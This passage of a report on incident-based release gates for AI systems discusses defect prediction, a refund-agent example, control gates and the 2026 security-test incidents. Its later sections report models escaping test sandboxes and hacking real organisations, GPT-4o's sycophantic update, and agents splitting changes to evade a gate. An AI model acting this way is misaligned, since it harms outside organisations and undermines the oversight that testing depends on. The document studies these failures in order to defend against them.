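These results are much better than Meta's or ING's, but some of the reasons may not apply in practice. The researchers tested on each tenth of the data in turn instead of splitting it by time, which can inflate scores. About 5% of the changes were harmful, and high precision is easier to achieve when harmful changes are more common. At the 0.17% base rate of Meta's 2024 test, the model's precision would fall from 93% to about 29% if it caught the same share of harmful changes and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones.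 Kurup and colleagues plan to run the model in shadow mode during live events before anyone relies on it.

### What carries over to AI systems

The most obvious obstacle is having too few releases. The refund company releases one version a week. If 2.4% of those were harmful, as at ING, it would take more than a century to collect the 149 harmful changes that Prime Video used. A developer that releases a few large models a year cannot learn a score from its own releases.

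A file's history, the strongest predictor at Meta, may also lose much of its value for language models. It is informative in ordinary code because a fault often stays near the code that caused it. In a language model, one new sentence in a prompt can change answers in conversations unrelated to it, and retraining can change everything at once. Because the parts are so hard to separate, past trouble with one of them is a weaker clue. The size of an edit is probably an even worse guide than it was at Prime Video.

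Harm from an AI system can also take longer to appear. Until it does, the change is recorded as harmless, and a predictive model trained on those records learns to treat similar changes as harmless too. Even after someone notices the harm, the cause could be the AI system's own model, the prompt, a retrieved document or an unusual customer. ING already struggles to link incidents to changes in ordinary software, and AI systems add more possible causes.

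The best reply is that companies change their prompts, tools and settings far more often than their models. A larger company that made 20 such changes every working day would make about 5,000 a year. At ING's rate, 120 of them would be harmful, and the company would match Prime Video's 149 in about 15 months. RADAR already assesses stored prompts by their own recent incidents. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes risk models for configuration changes, which are a major cause of Meta's incidents, though a smaller one than code. This work is less mature than the score for code.

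That reply is persuasive about quantity, but it doesn't explain how to identify what caused an incident. RADAR's prompts produce code, which engineers can test and whose failures often show up as outages, while a support agent's prompt produces conversations that somebody has to check. The company would need to release changes one at a time, or at least record them separately, because it can't tell which of five simultaneous edits caused a failure. After a failure, engineers could rerun the conversation many times with and without the latest change. If the agent fails equally often both ways, that change is probably not the cause.

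The refund company has 40 incidents, so it is better off with its written rule. It can borrow Meta's most useful predictor by checking whether a change touches a tool or a section of the prompt involved in a past incident. A match should lead only to extra review, since most matching changes will be harmless. If the company later has enough data to learn a score, it can use the score to decide which changes people examine first, and keep the payment cap regardless of the score.

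## When the failure is of a kind not on record

The refund company's rule compares each release with 40 past incidents. The comparison helps little when a release can fail in a way not seen in any of them, and it can also point the company to the wrong incident.

### Four ways to misread the record

| Error | In the refund example | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads "no match" as "safe" | A team wants the agent to change delivery addresses. No agent has done this before, so no incident applies, and the team reports no known risks | The log contains releases that went out with an empty list of incidents and no extra tests |
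| Staff force a new failure into an old class | The agent mistranslates the refund policy into Spanish. Staff file this under "outdated policy" and rewrite a text that was already correct | The usual remedy for the class has no effect |
| An old class returns by a new mechanism | A customer attaches someone else's receipt, and the agent takes the order number from it. The number matches, but the account is the wrong one | Customers report the old harm while the old standing test still passes |
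| An outdated incident blocks a system that no longer has the fault | The company's new payment service cannot pay a claim twice, but the delivery-claims incident still holds up releases | Engineers cannot reproduce the failure even with the safeguard removed |

Row 2 of the company's rule already holds releases with an empty list for review, which prevents anyone from treating the empty list as a sign of safety. Misfiling is harder to prevent, since busy staff tend to pick the nearest existing class. The company can offer an "other" option and check each quarter whether the usual remedy for a class would have stopped the incidents recently added to it.

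The stray receipt is a reason to keep separate fields for cause and harm. The original wrong-account incident had a different cause, a search by name, so the company would connect the two only if it searched by harm. It would then learn that an order number proves little if the customer supplies it.

An expiry date is a poor way to handle outdated incidents, because a fault that appears every three years would drop out of a two-year record before it came back. It is better to check the conditions again for each release and keep the old incident on file, with a note of what removed the fault. The note needs the same independent approval as any other correction to the record. Without these checks, the rule can only get stricter as incidents accumulate.

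### How often the next incident will be new

Six of the company's 12 failure classes contain a single incident, which suggests that other classes have yet to appear. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next incident is of a new class ≈ classes seen once / all incidents = 6 / 40 = 15%

This works because each of the 40 incidents on record can be compared with the other 39 as if it had just happened. Of the 40, 34 share a class with at least one other incident, and the remaining six would have looked new. If the next incident comes from the same mix as the last 40, it should have about a six in 40 chance of being new.

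The company should therefore expect about one incident in seven to be of a new kind. This estimate is rough because there are so few incidents, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The estimate applies to the next incident, not the next release, and doesn't measure how bad that incident will be. It also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody would notice.

The estimate depends on how staff sort the incidents. If they moved three of the six single incidents into larger classes, the estimate would fall to 3/40, or 7.5%, although the risk would be the same. Forcing new failures into old classes also makes the record look more complete than it is.

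A change in what the agent can do, or in who uses it, undermines the estimate more seriously. The support agent had never issued a refund when the 40 incidents happened, so the next ones will come from a different mix. Suppose refunds cause a third of next year's incidents, and half of those are of a new kind. The chance that an incident is new would then be:

(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 15%) ≈ 27%

But the 50% is a guess, and nothing in the record can confirm it.

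### Thousands of valid claims

Suppose that a month into the refund pilot, customers start using their own AI agents. The company's policy refunds $8 on any order that arrives more than two days late. Few customers used to bother claiming it, but their agents read the delivery emails and claim every time. In one week the company receives 4,000 claims, all of them valid, worth $32,000 in total.

None of the safeguards detects a problem. Each refund is under $50, each order gets only one, the money goes to the card that paid, and the order number matches. An auditor would find that the company owed every payment, so the rollback rule, which counts wrong payments, would not trigger. The release gate runs only when the company changes its agent, and here only the users have changed.

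The payment software stops all refunds once they reach $1,000 a day, which is enough for 125 of these claims. Over the week, it pays at most 875 claims and refuses at least 3,125 customers who were entitled to their money. A customer who asks for a refund on a broken kettle in the afternoon also gets nothing. The daily limit still protects the company from a large loss, but not as the company intended, because it withholds refunds the company promised its customers.

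There are no duplicates here, so staff would achieve nothing by filing all this under "claim paid twice" and tightening the check for duplicates. The policy was affordable only because most people ignored it. Whether to honour the claims, change the policy or raise the limit is a business decision that no past incident can settle. A rule can only make sure that a person learns about the problem quickly.

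### Choosing a default by its cost

A company has to decide in advance what happens to a release that matches nothing on record. It can allow the release, allow it within limits, send it to a reviewer or block it. The best choice depends mostly on whether limits would contain the harm.

Suppose an unfamiliar release has a 10% chance of causing an incident. Blocking a harmless release costs $600 in lost benefit. A review costs $200 and catches 60% of harmful releases. A limited release costs $100 in extra monitoring and, where the limits work, cuts the harm to a tenth. The expected costs are:

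| Default | Harm of $5,000 that limits can contain | Harm of $500,000 that limits cannot contain |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | $500 | $50,000 |
| Block | $540 | $540 |
| Review | $400 | $20,200 |
| Limited release | $150 | $50,100 |

A limited release is cheapest for small overpayments, because a cap on payments also caps the loss. For something like a leak of the whole customer database, which could happen in the first conversation, a limited release is the worst choice and blocking is by far the cheapest. But a company that blocked everything unfamiliar would never gain experience with anything new, including refunds.

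The company often won't know in advance which column it is in, and finding out is a good use of a review. The reviewer should mainly ask whether the proposed limits would contain the worst plausible harm. If they would, the company can release the system within those limits. If not, it should block the release until the developers add a safeguard that works.

### What happens when software meets an unknown case

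Experiments have tested three of these defaults in automatic checks, though the checks covered agents' individual actions or code changes and not model releases.

VeriWeave, software that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built to authorise agents' actions, sends an action to a person if no rule covers it. In 60,000 synthetic cases, the full system never allowed an action it should have stopped. When this default was switched off, the system wrongly allowed actions in 12.8% of all cases. The correct answers in this test followed the same logic as the software, so the test shows that the default works as designed but doesn't measure how often real unfamiliar actions are harmful.

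On the 150 cases that two people judged, VeriWeave again allowed nothing it should have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. These needless reviews come from the general caution of its rules, not only from how it treats unknown actions. The language model in the same comparison also allowed nothing it should have stopped, and it sent only one acceptable action to review. But only 70 of the cases were actions that should have been stopped, so by the formula for clean runs, either system could still wrongly allow up to about 4% of such actions.

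Blocking unknown cases can be more disruptive. Yang and Li (2026), in *BTAE*, describe a gate that checks a coding agent's changes before accepting the work as finished. If the gate cannot determine which other code a program will load, it blocks the change. It accepted all 60 ordinary valid tasks but blocked all 15 valid tasks that used "lazy loading", in which a program loads a standard library only when it needs it. The technique is common and usually harmless, but the gate could not determine in advance what the program would load.

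The same gate also let some unknown cases through. Yang and Li planted faults in 560 trials, and with its settings protected from tampering, the gate accepted 62 of the faulty changes. All 62 were outside its coverage, 40 because they involved files not written in Python and 22 because they loaded code in indirect ways that the gate did not detect. A rule to block unknown cases works only if the gate can detect that a case is unknown. The refund company has the same problem with its customers' agents, because each claim looks familiar.

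Yang and Li also warn that an agent could split a risky change into small patches that each count as low risk. Their gate compares the files with a fixed starting point, so it can assess the patches together. The refund company likewise needs to check total claims as well as individual ones.

A gate can also crash before it establishes whether a case is safe. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four fixed checks placed between a simulated airline agent and its booking tools. If a check crashes, the system records the error and lets the action through, so that a bug in the check doesn't block valid requests. The checks raised a small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, mostly because of one check that was right all 161 times it stopped an action. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so needless blocks are a reasonable concern when designing a gate.

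Letting actions through when a check crashes is reasonable in a simulation, where a wrong booking harms nobody, but it would be a bad choice for payments. Unusual requests are the most likely to crash a check written for ordinary ones, so the check would tend to fail when the company most needed it. An attacker could also learn to crash it on purpose. The refund company's payment software should alert an engineer and refuse the payment whenever it cannot run the check.

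Review is a more practical default for releases than for actions. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a person who had to review more than a third of the harmless ones, as in the 150 cases, would soon fall behind or stop reading carefully. The refund company makes one release a week, so it can review every release that matches nothing on record.

### Triggers that need no precedent

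Some events are serious enough to justify action even if nothing like them has happened before and nobody has confirmed any harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An incident passes through eight criteria, and the result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

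Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt:

- A model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone takes a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's control.
- The developer loses control of the model.

Gomez and colleagues borrow the approach from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen a model but not what the thief does with it.

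Novelty was also considered as a criterion, but rejected because it isn't enough on its own. This fits with reviewing unfamiliar releases instead of blocking them all. Most new things are harmless, so novelty is a reason to look more closely, but the strength of the response should depend on the possible harm.

The refund company can write similar triggers. If money reaches any card other than the one that paid for the order, the refund tool shuts off at once. If the agent uses a tool that its version isn't supposed to have, the whole agent stops. Neither rule depends on the 40 incidents or requires anyone to work out the cause first.

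Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. They also used the exercise to look for weaknesses in existing rules, chiefly the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They found four designs that tend to miss incidents. The last column applies each to the refund company:

| Design | Example in current law | In the refund example |
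|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for confirmed harm | Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage | The company ignores a payment to a stranger's card until a customer complains |
| The rule considers each incident alone | SB 53 has no provision for adding up related incidents | The software approves 4,000 claims one at a time |
| Nobody can test the threshold in practice | The EU AI Act covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but developers have no agreed way to detect them | The rule stops releases that cause "serious damage to trust" |
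| The rule expects each harm to have a start and an end | Both laws deal with separate events, which suits continuing psychological harm poorly | The agent discourages a few valid claims every day |

The framework groups incidents that share a cause and scores their combined severity. In one test case, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image on its own scored too low to escalate, but together they crossed the threshold.

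For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses, but they note that AI incident records are still too small to establish what is normal. The refund company can do this more easily because it logs every claim. It usually receives about 33 claims a day, but its customers' agents send an average of 571. A rule that alerts a person when claims per 1,000 orders reach double the recent average would probably trigger on the first day.

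A single company may still see only part of a pattern. If the customers' agents spread their claims across 50 shops, each shop might see an increase too small to notice. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that pattern-based triggers often require data from several developers, with shared definitions and agreements about who may see which data.

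The study is better evidence that these blind spots exist than of how often they matter. The same researchers chose the ten incidents, designed the framework and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions, and that the framework is itself built around separate events.

### What OpenAI's release process missed in April 2025

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after it did well in offline tests and a small user trial, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

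People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the failure, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. Researchers there were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A gate that compared each change separately with past incidents would probably have passed them all, so developers also need to test the combined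 version.

A record of earlier releases would not have helped much either. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Even five releases without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

OpenAI added a test and changed its release rules. It committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It can now block a launch based on testers' impressions or indirect measures, even when trials with users look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which volunteers could try some new models and give direct feedback.

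This lets OpenAI block a release over a failure for which it has no test, but it doesn't specify how strong a tester's doubt has to be. A more mechanical version might hold a release whenever two testers independently record a concern that no test covers, until someone writes a test for it. Requiring two testers should delay fewer harmless releases than acting on one tester's doubt.

### The testing incidents of 2026

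In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were hacking exercises against invented targets, and the models were not supposed to have internet access.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that announcement led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to start reviewing its own tests two days later. By July 24 it had found three incidents, all in test environments from Irregular, an outside testing company, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

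| Developer | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | August | September 9 |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Google | May | End of July | By September 19 |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July | August 5 |

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the dates for Google, which did not think the incidents required public disclosure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google's announcement came after most other labs had disclosed a security lapse. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) gives the date of Meta's disclosure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers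 in late July.

A shared record would almost certainly not have prevented the incidents of April and May, because nobody had yet noticed the one in January. Anthropic and Irregular did not know about the open connection until July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't detected anything either. If someone had noticed the January incident within a few weeks and told the other developers, they would have had time to check their own connections.

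After OpenAI published its case, companies shared information quickly. Anthropic found three incidents within three days of that announcement and told Irregular three days later. By then Google's incidents were about two months old, so its seven weeks of silence could not have caused them, but the delay deprived other developers and testing companies of another warning. Without a date for Meta's incident, it is impossible to tell whether an earlier warning could have prevented it.

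A trigger that didn't depend on past incidents would have been more useful in January. The company running the test could have stopped it automatically as soon as the model contacted any address outside the test environment. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. These checks have to be in place before testing begins, because a gate that controls only the release comes too late to prevent harm during the tests that inform it.

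Searching old logs for a newly discovered kind of failure takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

### One kind of failure, several causes

Irregular regards the breaches at all four developers as one issue. But Reuters reports that configuration errors let the models at Meta and Anthropic reach the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent exploited a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a case in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised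 actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

A rule that checked only for an open connection would have caught the misconfigured tests. It would have missed OpenAI's case, where the environment appeared to be closed, and would have been irrelevant at the Institute. A gate that matched incidents by harm would have linked all of these cases. The company could then have asked what else they had in common, including how the models behaved once they were online.

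In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anyone who had closed the incidents as "misconfiguration" in July would have fixed the network without addressing the models' behaviour.

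Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of failure, because it had described milder forms in earlier reports on its models. But its tests before release had not revealed how severe the behaviour could be, because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

Public databases were a poor substitute for the developers' own accounts. Meta's model acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to a statement quoted by Shepparton News. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". The OECD's monitor, which summarises news reports automatically, produced three entries that appear to describe the same event:

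- *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property.
- *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred.
- *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines it with an unrelated court ruling about children's mental health.

A gate that read these entries without a person's help could count one incident as three, with conflicting severities.

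Anthropic has since turned its incidents into tests that it runs before release. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. It also hasn't found a single root cause. Under the test for resolved incidents set out earlier, these incidents would still be open, and the lower rate in simulation isn't yet evidence that the remedy works.
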